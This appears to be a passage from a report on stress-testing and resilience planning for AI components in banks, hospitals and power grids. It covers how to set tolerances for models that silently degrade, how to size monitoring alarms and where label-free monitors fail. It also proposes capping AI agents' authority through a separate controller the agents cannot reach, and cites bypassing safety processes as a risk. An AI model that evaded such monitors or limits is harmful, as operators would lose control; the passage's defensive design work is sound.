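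Publication raises a different problem here than in a capital test. In our earlier example, the second screening model got 120 of 300 test payments wrong. A supplier that obtained those payments could correct all 120 answers and leave the model almost as likely to fail on new payments of the same kind. To prevent this, the bank can publish the standard, such as the share of true matches a model may miss, so that the supplier knows what it has to achieve, but keep the payments secret and replace some of them for each test.

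A recovery test needs less secrecy. If the bank announces that it will run payments without the model for four hours, and managers respond by training more analysts, that training also prepares the bank for a real outage. Managers could still cheat by bringing in extra analysts for the day, so the bank should keep the date secret.

The board should set aside money to rebuild a missing fallback before the test begins, much as capital was promised to banks in 2009. Without that money, managers have a reason to choose a scenario that will not reveal that the fallback is missing. The board should also decide in advance who may restrict or withdraw the model. It should not average results across years as the Federal Reserve will. If the fallback handled 98 percent of payments last year and 40 percent this year because analysts have left, the bank needs to act on the 40 percent rather than the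 average of 69 percent, which describes neither year.

OFHEO could have corrected its main error by re-estimating its model from millions of recent loans. AI operators mostly lack such data. Our bank has no comparable record of AI failures, so it would have to borrow from the history of something similar. Banks that did this before 2008 went badly wrong, often by assuming that new mortgage-backed securities would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues reconstructed such a test using the highest default rates ever recorded for company bonds, and cut the price of the remaining bonds by three times their worst annual loss. Actual losses on the securities were still much worse than in the test for every rating except the highest.

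An ordinary outage could be just as poor a guide to silent degradation. The network failure that stopped several Claude models in December 2025 lasted 78 minutes, while the routing bug that degraded some Claude answers earlier that year lasted 30 days. If our bank tripled the length of the outage to be cautious, it would prepare for just under four hours of disruption and conclude that it was within its tolerance.

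AI operators also have no tested equivalent of the credit and property-price figures that can help predict a banking crisis. Rapid growth in a bank's dependence on one model might be a warning sign, but nobody has compared it with later failures.

The bank does have one advantage over a capital regulator, which cannot cause a recession to check its estimates. The bank can switch off its screening model in a rehearsal, count the payments that get through and repeat the exercise after every major change. Within a few years, these rehearsals would give the bank its own record of how long recovery takes, though they would not show how often the model will fail.

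## What exercises and losses of automation show about recovery

If our bank rehearsed payments without its screening model, it could learn from other industries' experience. Central banks, nuclear regulators and power companies have rehearsed operational failures for years, and researchers have measured how well doctors and pilots work without automation they are used to. Few of the rehearsals involved AI, but they show a lot about how well plans work after a failure.

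### Corrupted payment data

In 2022, the Bank of England asked firms that provide or use a UK retail payment system to work through a hypothetical attack on its data. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes a scenario in which an attacker, with help from an insider, changes payee details at two firms at once to redirect payments, and staff confirm the attack outside business hours. The firms worked out their responses on paper, and the Bank did not grade them as pass or fail.

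The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had set an impact tolerance for the whole financial system, under which payments should go out by the end of the day they are due. It already suspected that rushing to meet this deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it, and the test strengthened that view. In March 2023 the committee changed the tolerance to allow for such cases, and for cases in which a firm cannot restore its service until a third party recovers.

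Suppose our bank learns at 9 p.m. that someone has changed the payee on 500 of the 50,000 payments due by midnight, but not which 500. If it sends them all, 500 payments go to thieves, who may empty the accounts before morning. It could hold them all, but then 49,500 correct payments would be late. With a clean copy of the payee details, it might confirm 45,000 payments by midnight, send those, and hold the other 5,000, which include all the altered ones. Breeden and Mackinnon therefore told firms to have sources of clean data and tools for comparing records ready before an attack.

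Errors by the screening model would be harder to correct. The bank can look up a payee in an old copy, but no correct decision yet exists on which payments to hold, so analysts would have to review the payments themselves. Twenty analysts who together review 400 payments an hour would need more than 12 hours to review 5,000.

Breeden and Mackinnon also recommended ways to reduce harm while payments are down, such as emergency cash and larger overdrafts. These would help whatever caused the failure. A customer needs the same overdraft whether a model wrongly held their wages or an attacker redirected them.

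The test assumed that staff had already found the altered data, and it did not examine the controls that should have prevented or detected the attack. That is reasonable for a test of recovery, but a firm could have done very well in it and still taken years to notice a fault like Starling's.

### The 2024 tests in the UK and the euro area

For its next test, the Bank of England moved to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. A&O Shearman's *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that participants modeled a suspected attack on transaction settlement, a confirmed attack, and a longer one.

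Some participants chose to process no transactions during the disruption. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) reports two reasons. Some firms thought partial processing would make it harder to reconcile their records afterward, which could delay full recovery. Others believed the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritizing some customers over others. The FCA replied that firms should consider prioritizing the payments that matter most to markets and financial stability, and that rigidly processing payments in order of arrival was more likely to break the rules.

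This misunderstanding could have done serious harm in a real disruption. Suppose our bank loses its model and must rely on its analysts, who can clear only 1,600 of the 120,000 payments due in the next four hours. If 1,000 of the 120,000 are urgent, such as house purchases, analysts working in order of arrival would clear only about 13 of them. If the bank can pick out the urgent payments, the analysts can clear all 1,000 in two and a half hours. The bank therefore needs a way to identify them without the failed model.

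Participants also had to decide whether to disconnect from a system that might be under attack. Disconnecting can stop an attack from spreading, but it also stops every transaction that needs the connection. The Bank encouraged firms to explore whether they could keep a reduced connection instead, and to plan how they would reconnect. Our bank would face a similar choice if it suspected a security breach at its AI provider, and might have to choose before the provider knew what had happened.

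According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, firms in the test had mature modeling and response capabilities but did not fully understand the system-wide tolerance or how a disruption could lead to financial instability. One explanation, from *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, is that a firm may put its own recovery first without fully accounting for the harm to others. A system-wide exercise can correct this, but one designed to find weaknesses in a single firm probably will not.

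The European Central Bank (ECB) tested 109 banks in the same year. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems (ECB, 2024). All the banks answered a questionnaire and supplied documents, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery of their systems and provide evidence that it had worked. The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but still needed to improve, including by making sure they could meet their own recovery objectives and by properly assessing their dependence on outside technology suppliers.

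For the other 81 banks, the test produced evidence mainly about their plans. Even an excellent plan for restoring a database fails if the backup is unreadable. Similarly, a plan to return to a previous version of an AI model fails if the provider no longer offers that version or if the bank has since changed the software around it. The bank can check this in an afternoon by trying to switch back.

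### Nuclear plants and power grids

In March 2011, an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant off from outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators, so three reactors overheated and melted down. European governments then called for stress tests of every nuclear plant in the EU. In their specification for the tests, European regulators told operators to assume that their lines of defense would fail one after another, however unlikely this was. UK financial firms also ignore probability when they set an impact tolerance.

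Operators estimated how much stronger an earthquake and how much higher a flood each plant could withstand than its designers had planned for. They also estimated how much time staff would have to prevent fuel damage if the plant lost all power or its main source of cooling water. National regulators checked these estimates. Between January and April 2012, teams of experts from other countries then reviewed the national reports and visited some of the plants. Seventeen countries took part, including Switzerland and Ukraine.

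In October 2012, the European Commission reported that it had found no technical reason to close any nuclear plant, but that practically all of them needed safety improvements. At four reactors in two countries, operators would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or main cooling. A pass alone would not have shown this. A hospital could report its own tests in the same way, by estimating how many hours its emergency department could rank patients by hand before waiting times became dangerous, and what would shorten that period.

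The specification also asked operators to look for cliff edges, points at which slightly worse conditions lead to a much worse outcome. For example, a wall may keep out a 5-meter flood, while a 5.1-meter flood submerges every pump behind it. Embedded AI can have cliff edges too. Cloudflare's bot detector worked with up to 200 features and crashed when the file listed more. Tests using only slightly longer files than usual would not have revealed the problem.

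Peer review is harder to copy. Banks may be reluctant to show competitors how their sanctions screening fails, whereas reactor owners do not usually compete for customers across borders. The nuclear reviewers could also use well-established physics to work out how fast fuel heats up, but nobody can calculate how quickly a model's errors will harm people. Even in the nuclear results, most of the margins were calculated and untested, since no one would cut off the cooling of a running reactor to check them.

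North American power companies rehearse with many more people but publish less about individual sites. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, has held an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. For two days, utilities respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks using their own plans and staff, without touching the live grid. Executives and officials then discuss a worse scenario in a tabletop exercise. More than 15,000 people from about 250 organizations took part in November 2023.

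GridEx is well suited to finding problems between organizations. For instance, its reports have repeatedly recommended that utilities prepare ways to communicate when ordinary phone and data networks are down. But each utility can adapt the scenario to its own system, so participation alone is weak evidence that a utility would maintain power in a real emergency. The Bank of England gave firms similar freedom in 2022, provided they kept the scenario equally severe.

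### Where AI appears in the exercises

An exercise can treat AI as the attacker's tool or as the component that fails. The Bank of England's next big test seems to be mainly about attackers. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test will include a scenario involving frontier AI. It will examine how single firms and the whole sector respond to "AI-related operational disruption" and restore their services. That phrase could cover a failed model, but the plans are about sophisticated cyber incidents. Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, also focused on attacks in a July letter to the Treasury Committee. He wrote that AI is likely to make them faster, larger and more complex, and that this raises the bar for a severe but plausible scenario.

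The UK authorities have scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on coordinating their responses to several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. The G7 countries' financial authorities, including the UK's, ran a cross-border exercise on 18 May, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). Such exercises can show whether officials share information and reach decisions in time, but not whether any bank can process payments.

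In the US, CISA held two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024 with other agencies and companies. The first, in June, brought together more than 50 specialists to discuss how to respond to a security incident involving an AI system. The second, in September, dealt with an incident in financial services. These exercises came closer to testing the failure of an AI system, but the cause was still an attack.

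| Exercise | What fails | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2022 and 2024 | Payee data, then settlement | None |
| ECB, 2024 | Banks' core databases | None |
| CISA, 2024 | An AI system, after a security incident | Component under attack |
| UK industry, October 2026 | A global cloud provider | None in the published description, though any models running there would stop |
| UK authorities, December 2026 | Several services at once | Mainly the attacker's tool |
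| Bank of England, 2027 | Financial services, after cyber incidents | Mainly the attacker's tool |

None of these exercises is known to include an AI component that fails without obvious signs and without an attacker. The Bank of England has reason to add one, because its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups.

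A scenario about attackers could still test some AI failures. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) considers a supplier shutting down a shared service as a precaution. If that supplier provides the screening model, our bank loses the model even though nobody has attacked the bank. Bailey also pointed out that AI may reveal so many software flaws that firms have to install fixes faster than they can safely test them, which could cause errors and outages without any malicious use. A faulty fix could change a model's output as easily as crash a server. The 2027 scenario could include both a precautionary shutdown and a faulty fix with little extra work.

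The October 2026 exercise was an industry simulation of disruption at a global cloud company. The Bank of England has aligned its own 2026 test with that exercise and expects to publish findings in summer 2027, according to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*. Firms take part voluntarily. The Bank also plans to invite companies it does not regulate to join its tests as observers and advisers, so an AI developer could take part.

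A real outage followed in the same month. On 20 October, a Google Cloud failure affected customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Revolut and others (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). Neely (2026), in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, traces it to a power problem in one part of Google's London operations and says Revolut's app and cards were still not working fully at 5 p.m. Neely contrasts Revolut with Monzo, which has built a completely separate backup bank, and concludes that design was as much to blame as bad luck. This is plausible, but Neely gives no evidence that Monzo had to use its backup that day.

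The Bank is considering whether to expect something similar more widely, in the form of a "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service. Such backups seem rare nationally too. Of 25 central banks surveyed, 92 percent said offline ways to pay were unavailable or limited, according to Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*.

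### Whether doctors and pilots keep their skills

Many operators would rely on people if their AI failed, and people may get worse at a task when they stop doing it unaided. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out suspicious areas on the screen. Afterward, the doctors used it in some examinations but not others.

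The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done in the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after it (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

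The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centers performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before the change, although AI has usually increased detection in randomized trials. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for everything. The doctors may also have come to rely on the AI so much that they searched less carefully even when it was on.

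An operator should therefore treat a loss of skill within months as a real possibility, not an established rate. It can learn more about its own staff by measuring their unaided work, starting before the AI arrives because that baseline cannot be collected later. It also needs to measure enough cases to detect a decline. With only 100 patients in each group, a fall of six points would have been no larger than the typical random error in the comparison, so a bank that gives its analysts 100 old alerts once a year could easily miss a decline of that size.

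Airline pilots have long relied on automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the plane was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practiced these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these tasks.

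Hand control can suffer too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 pilots to fly a precise landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, who make far more landings. The groups also differed in the planes they flew, so lack of practice may not be the only cause. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can fly less precisely than a colleague and still land safely.

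In both studies, pilots were told what to do in a simulator, but in a real failure they may have to take over without warning. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew lost control, and the plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people on board. French accident investigators found that the copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

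If bank analysts are like the pilots in Casner's study, they may still be able to compare two names but have forgotten how to run the whole process. They may not know which payments to take first, or may not notice that the sanctions list on their screens is a week old. A drill in which analysts receive alerts already sorted for them would not reveal these problems. The bank should have them start from the raw queue, with one of the usual data feeds missing, and see whether they notice.

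### The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian power distribution companies and opened circuit breakers remotely while staff watched. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that passed commands to substations, so dispatchers could not close the breakers from their control rooms.

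Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The automation took months to recover. The US government's alert on the attack, which drew on interviews with the companies, noted in February 2016 that they were still running under constrained operations.

The Ukrainian companies had several advantages that an operator that relies on AI may lack. Their equipment still had manual controls, and their crews knew how to use them. The fault and the remedy were also obvious, because breakers were open and needed closing. A water company that discovers its dosing model has been wrong for a week has to work out the right dose before it can correct the problem.

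Each manual action also restored power to many customers. At one of the companies, the attackers disconnected 30 substations that served about 80,000 customers, so a crew restored power to roughly 2,700 on average with each substation it brought back. By contrast, a bank analyst who reviews a payment releases only that payment. Manual recovery works well where a few actions restore service to many people, as at a substation or a pumping station, but it works badly where AI makes thousands of separate decisions an hour. In those services, the operator will probably need an automated fallback as well as people.

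### What a discussion, a simulation and a live switch-off can prove

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do. Our bank could hold one in a morning and find that two managers each believe the other has the authority to switch off the model, or that nobody has the provider's emergency number. It would learn almost nothing about how quickly it could recover, because participants can say "the analysts take over" without doing the several hours of work that would involve.

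In a simulation, staff work on a copy of the system. The bank can find out that 20 analysts clear 250 payments an hour instead of the 400 in the plan. It can also give the analysts wrong scores. But a copy never matches the live system exactly, so a fallback that works in the simulation may fail in real use, for example because its password has expired.

A live switch-off provides the best evidence about recovery from an outage. If the bank removes the model at a busy hour and payments continue, then the fallback, its connections and the people on duty all worked that day. To limit the risk, the bank can start by sending 5 percent of its 30,000 payments an hour through the old rules engine. If the engine holds 3 percent of those, the analysts receive 45 an hour. That is enough to reveal an expired password, but not whether the analysts could handle the 900 an hour they would receive at full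 volume. The bank should replay a full hour's payments on a copy of the system before it increases the share.

Even a full switch-off does not show whether staff would notice a model that is still running but wrong, because they know when the exercise begins. UK cybersecurity tests partly address this problem. American regulators mostly use tabletop exercises, but UK regulators have testers attack banks' live systems, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* explains that these tests assess protection and detection as well as response.

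Airports use a gentler method that suits AI failures better than a simulated attack. Their software occasionally adds an image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag to test whether the screener spots it, then reveals that the weapon was not real. Our bank could mix invented payments with wrong scores into its live queue and have a separate system delete them before any money moves. It could then measure how many hours pass before anyone reports that the model is releasing payments it should hold.

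## How to set a tolerance for a service that stays up but goes wrong

Suppose a drill with planted errors shows that our bank's analysts take 30 hours to notice that the screening model is releasing payments it should hold. The bank can't use its four-hour tolerance to judge whether that is too slow, because that tolerance limits how long payments can stop, and they never stopped. The bank also needs a limit on wrong output. Shelby's framework for AI resilience includes setting one as part of a longer process.

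### Shelby's framework

Shelby proposes five steps that extend the resilience work UK financial firms already do, so they don't have to build a separate system for AI. The firm first lists every AI component behind each important business service, including those inside products it has bought. It then sorts the components into four tiers, based on how badly each one's failure would damage the service and how easily the firm could do without it.

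| Tier | Importance to the service | If the firm loses the component | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing can take over | Tell the board, plan an exit, and try to create an alternative |
| 2 | High | A slower method or another supplier can take over | Set a tolerance for running without it, and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Nothing can take over | Contain it, and watch that nobody comes to rely on it for important work |
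| 4 | Low | Another supplier can take over | Ordinary monitoring |

In the third step, the firm extends its impact tolerances to cover correctness. It then staffs its fallbacks and exercises them. Finally, it adds up everything that depends on each supplier. One supplier's model might answer customers' questions, help staff with internal work and read new customers' documents. These uses may not be critical individually, but they could all fail at once.

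A component can change tier while the AI stays the same. In one of Shelby's examples, a customer-service assistant belongs in Tier 2 because a staffed contact center could take over its work. If managers later shrink the center because the assistant is doing well, the assistant moves towards Tier 1.

Shelby reports no trials of the proposed framework, so there is no evidence yet that firms following its steps recover faster, or that two firms would give the same component the same grade. Shelby acknowledges that the grades are qualitative and that one firm cannot see how many others share its supplier. The framework was designed for the UK and EU, and it covers attackers who use AI only in outline.

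Shelby concedes another limitation, which matters more for setting a tolerance. The third step assumes that a firm can detect a model's decline, but this is much harder when the firm uses the model through a provider's interface and may get a new version without notice. Outside suppliers provide more than half of the surveyed UK firms' most important AI systems.

The tiers also depend on what happens if the firm loses a component, not on what happens if the component is wrong. A second supplier would put our bank's screening model in Tier 2, but the bank would switch to it only after somebody noticed the errors. Shelby does not explain how to set the limit on wrong output.

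### From tolerable harm to a time limit

An operator can find it by starting with the most harm it would accept and working out how soon a failure would cause that much:

time to breach = tolerable harm ÷ (rate of new harm − rate of repair).

If repair keeps pace with new harm, the service never breaches this limit. Otherwise, the operator has to detect the failure, decide what to do and switch to a fallback before the service breaches the limit.

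A bank larger than ours might handle 1,000,000 payments a day. Its screening model normally blocks 0.1 percent of them by mistake, or 1,000 a day. Staff can find and release up to 4,000 of these a day, so no backlog forms. The bank sets its tolerance at a backlog of 20,000. Then the model degrades and wrongly blocks 1 percent of payments, or 10,000 a day. Staff can still release only 4,000, so the backlog grows by 6,000 a day and passes the tolerance after 3.3 days. There has been no outage, and about 99 percent of payments have gone through as usual.

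The result depends heavily on the people doing the repairs. If reviewers decide whether to release a payment by reading the model's explanation for blocking it, they may confirm every mistake, in which case nothing is repaired and the bank breaches its tolerance in 2 days. If they judge payments independently but are out of practice and release only 2,000 a day, the bank has 2.5 days.

The bank should base the 20,000 limit on what happens to customers. At 4,000 releases a day, the last payment in a backlog of 20,000 waits five days. If the bank decides that no customer should wait more than two days, the limit has to be 8,000, and the same failure breaches it in 1.3 days. A strict reading of the UK rules might require an even lower limit, because the definition in the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) covers intolerable harm to "any one or more" of a firm's clients. A customer who loses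 a house because of one blocked payment has suffered that harm even if the backlog is small. The bank could therefore set a separate, much shorter time limit for house purchases and wages.

Switching systems does not remove the backlog. Suppose the bank moves to its old rules engine after 1.75 days, with 10,500 payments waiting. If the engine wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of payments, staff reduce the backlog by 3,000 a day and clear it in 3.5 days. If it wrongly blocks 0.4 percent, staff can only just keep up with newly blocked payments, and the backlog stays at 10,500. This is a reason to set recovery time objectives well inside impact tolerances, which the FCA's *Operational resilience* notes that firms commonly do.

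Real repairs can take far longer than these. Faults in a monitoring system at Coinbase Europe, a cryptocurrency company, kept it from properly checking about 30.4 million transactions over 12 months, or roughly 83,000 a day, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025). The company took almost three years to finish checking them, at about a third of that daily rate.

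Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025) reports that Coinbase attributed the failures to three coding errors affecting five of its 21 checks for suspicious activity, and said it fixed the code within two to three weeks of finding them. A recovery time objective for the software would have covered only those weeks, not the three years.

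The late checks produced 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions, about one for every 11,000 transactions reviewed. Coinbase could have measured harm by the number of unchecked transactions or the number of late reports. Late reports are closer to what the authorities care about, but the company could count them only after doing the checks. A practical tolerance would use the number of unchecked transactions, which the company could know the same day, and the rate at which past checks had led to reports.

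### How many errors should raise an alarm

The larger bank has 3.3 days to respond, counted from when the model degrades, not from when someone notices. To detect the problem, analysts could check a random sample of 1,000 payments a day without seeing the model's decisions. They should find about one wrongly blocked payment on a normal day and about ten on a day when 1 percent of payments are wrongly blocked.

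If the bank raises an alarm at five errors, it will raise a false alarm on about 0.4 percent of normal days and miss about 3 percent of bad days. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more bad days, and a lower one would do the reverse.

| Errors that raise the alarm | False alarms | Chance of missing a bad day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 29 a year | 0.3% |
| 5 | One or two a year | 3% |
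| 7 | One in about 30 years | 13% |

Suppose the model degrades at midnight and the analysts finish checking the day's sample 24 hours later. Managers take six hours to decide, and engineers take 12 to switch to the rules engine. The bank therefore switches after 1.75 days, well within the limit. Even if the first day's sample misses the failure, the second day's will probably catch it, and the bank will switch after 2.75 days with 16,500 payments waiting. But if the reviewers who release payments rely on the failed model, a miss on the first day leads to a backlog of 27,500. The bank then has a 97 percent chance of staying within its tolerance. If the analysts who check the sample also rely on the model, they may never raise an alarm.

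Most alarms will be false if real failures are rare. At a threshold of five errors, a bank whose model fails once every two years would get two or three false alarms for each real one. The first response should therefore be easy to carry out, such as checking another 1,000 payments immediately. On a normal day, the chance that both samples reach five errors is about 1 in 75,000. The bank must count the time the second sample takes as part of its response time.

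The same daily sample works for a smaller failure but is too slow for a much larger one. At 0.5 percent, wrongful blocks exceed the staff's capacity by 1,000 a day, so the backlog takes 20 days to reach 20,000. Each day's sample has a 56 percent chance of raising the alarm, so the bank will almost certainly detect the failure in time. At 3 percent, the sample would almost certainly reveal the failure, but the backlog passes 20,000 in about 18 hours, before the analysts have finished the sample. For failures that large, the bank needs an automatic alarm that counts all blocked payments every few minutes.

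A gradual decline leaves more time to respond than a sudden failure. If the rate of wrongful blocks starts at 0.1 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, the backlog passes 20,000 payments on the ninth day. The alarm has about a 99 percent chance of sounding by the end of the sixth day, when 6,000 payments are waiting.

Wrongly released payments are much harder to find. Suppose 100 of the million payments a day are going to people on a sanctions list, and the model begins to miss half of them. A daily random sample of 1,000 payments would include one of the missed payments about every 20 days. The bank would detect the problem sooner by planting 100 fictitious sanctioned names a day in its screening. If the model normally misses two of them and now misses 50, the bank will know within a day. Shelby also recommends such test cases, but they would reveal little about a new way of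 disguising a name that nobody had thought to plant.

Even a company that builds AI models has taken longer than 3.3 days to detect a problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the 2026 complaints about Claude Code to three changes, which Anthropic reversed after 34, 15 and 4 days. The first deliberately traded quality for speed, which Anthropic later judged a mistake. The second was a bug that human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests missed, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The third was an instruction to write briefly. Anthropic's usual tests had shown no decline over several weeks, but a broader set later showed a 3 percent drop.

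Anthropic was not working to a harm limit, and a worse programming assistant is less urgent than a blocked wage payment. Still, a bank whose plan assumes it will detect a problem within one day should have evidence from its own drills that it can.

### When the truth arrives weeks later

An analyst can often tell from the records that a block was a mistake, but missed fraud may stay hidden until the victim complains. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the usual delay in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days after the decision.

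Suppose a bank's fraud model normally misses 100 frauds a day. Criminals change their methods, and it begins to miss 400. The bank has decided that it could tolerate 3,000 extra frauds from one failure. It cannot undo them, so the rate of repair is zero, and at 300 extra frauds a day it reaches its limit in 10 days. If the bank learns whether each payment was fraudulent only after 30 days, 9,000 extra frauds will have happened before it sees the first evidence, and it will be 20 days too late even if it decides to switch and does so immediately.

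The bank may be able to use the complaints that arrive early. If one victim in ten complains within two days, the number of quick complaints about a day's payments should rise from about 10 to about 40. An alarm set at 20 would go off on about 0.3 percent of normal days and would almost never miss the change. This works only if victims of the new fraud complain as quickly as victims of the old one. Someone who has put money into a fake investment may not realize for months that it is fake.

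A monitor can also look for warning signs without knowing the true outcomes, by comparing today's payments with those in the model's training data or by tracking how confident the model is. The evidence for these methods is mixed. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025) applied statistical process control, a long-established method of spotting unusual variation in factory output, and got promising results in numerical simulations. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a mental-health model's positive predictions that were right fell from 78 percent to below 70 percent, and none of the monitors that worked without true outcomes gave a reliable signal. Each check compared 22 features of the data, so some features crossed the alarm threshold by chance even when nothing had changed.

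The same simulation tested an alarm based on true outcomes. The alarm sounded soon after the decline began if outcomes were known at once, and several steps later if they took a week to become known. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, it did not sound before the simulation ended.

A model's confidence can also be falsely reassuring. If a model gives each of 1,000 payments a 2 percent chance of fraud, a monitor may estimate that 20 are fraudulent. But a model that doesn't recognize a new type of fraud will also give it a low probability, so the estimate stays low. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that this method typically overestimates performance when the underlying pattern changes. A bank can reasonably investigate when such a monitor raises an alarm, but it should not take the absence of an alarm as evidence that the model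 is working.

Late information can also be out of date. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay before the true outcome is known by the time the pattern takes to change. At a ratio of 0.25, the outcome is known while it is still useful, but at 2, the pattern has disappeared by then. If criminals change methods over 15 days and complaints take 30 days to arrive, the ratio is 2, and a bank that retrains its model on those complaints will be teaching it to detect methods that criminals have already replaced.

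If the bank cannot shorten the delay, it has to reduce the harm the model can do each day. If it needs 32 days to learn the truth, decide and switch, it must keep extra frauds to about 94 a day to stay below 3,000. It could turn this tolerance into a limit on what the model may decide by itself, letting it release only small payments and payments to people the customer has paid before, and sending the rest through a separate check. Whether that is enough depends on where the extra frauds would occur, which the bank can estimate from past cases.

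### Hospitals, power grids and limits on authority

The bank's backlog works as a measure because staff can still release a blocked payment. They cannot undo a death in a hospital or a blackout on a power grid. If the tolerable number of such harms is close to zero, the formula leaves almost no time to detect an error. The operator instead has to limit what the component can do before a person or a separate system intervenes. This limit is a form of tolerance because it sets the most damage the operator will let a wrong output cause.

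The emergency department discussed earlier uses a model to rank patients by urgency. Suppose 300 people arrive each day, and 30 need treatment within the hour. The model degrades and gives three of those 30 a low priority, which is one dangerous mistake every eight hours on average. A check at the end of each day would come too late for several patients.

The hospital could let the model move patients up the queue but require a nurse to assess everyone it ranks low within 20 minutes. If the nurse reliably recognizes urgent cases, a wrong low ranking delays a patient by at most 20 minutes, however often the model makes one. With 200 low-ranked patients a day and three minutes for each, the checks take ten hours of nursing time a day. The nurse should assess the patient before looking at the model's ranking, because seeing it first may lead the nurse to repeat the model's mistake.

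The model can also cause harm by ranking too many patients as urgent, because they compete for the same doctors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a model used across the US veterans' health system whose false positives increased over time, and notes that clinicians accept fewer alerts as alerts repeat. It warns that accuracy measures alone can miss changes in workload and delay. The hospital could therefore cap the number of patients the model may mark as urgent. If the model marks 60 out of 300 patients when 30 is normal, staff would go back to ranking by hand.

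Medical guidance describes several levels of restriction. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends defined warning and stop thresholds, temporary suspension when safety is threatened, and a plan for returning to the previous version. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a hospital may recalibrate, restrict or withdraw a degraded system, depending on the risk. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European regulators urge hospitals to monitor models but don't specify how to detect a decline, so hospitals have to work out the details themselves.

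On a power grid, the damage can happen within seconds, so a person may have no time to check anything. Suppose the operator keeps 1,000 megawatts of fast reserve, and its largest power station produces 800. If that station fails, 200 megawatts of reserve remain. To be able to survive the loss of the station and the AI agents' worst command at the same time, the operator can let the agents change supply or demand by at most 200 megawatts in total before the reserve recovers.

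The limit must apply to all the agents together, because they may make the same mistake. Ten agents limited to 100 megawatts each could move 1,000 in total, so limiting each to 20 would cap the total at 200. A separate controller should enforce the limit, and the agents should have no access to its settings or to the equipment that disconnects faulty lines. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists bypassing safety processes as a significant risk of AI in essential services.

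Such limits also reduce how much the AI can help. An agent that may move only 20 megawatts cannot help much when the grid suddenly needs 300, and a hospital that checks every low ranking saves less nursing time than it had hoped. The operator should weigh the harm a limit prevents against the help it blocks, and set tighter limits on irreversible actions. The grid operator might let an agent freely reschedule overnight battery charging but forbid it to disconnect a neighborhood.

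The operator must also choose what happens when the component reaches its limit. Stopping the service is sometimes safest, as the PRA accepts for firms that cannot be sure of their data. A hospital cannot stop receiving patients, so it needs nurses ready to triage them. A grid operator needs simple automatic controls that keep supply and demand in balance without the AI agents.

### Whether the thresholds are arbitrary

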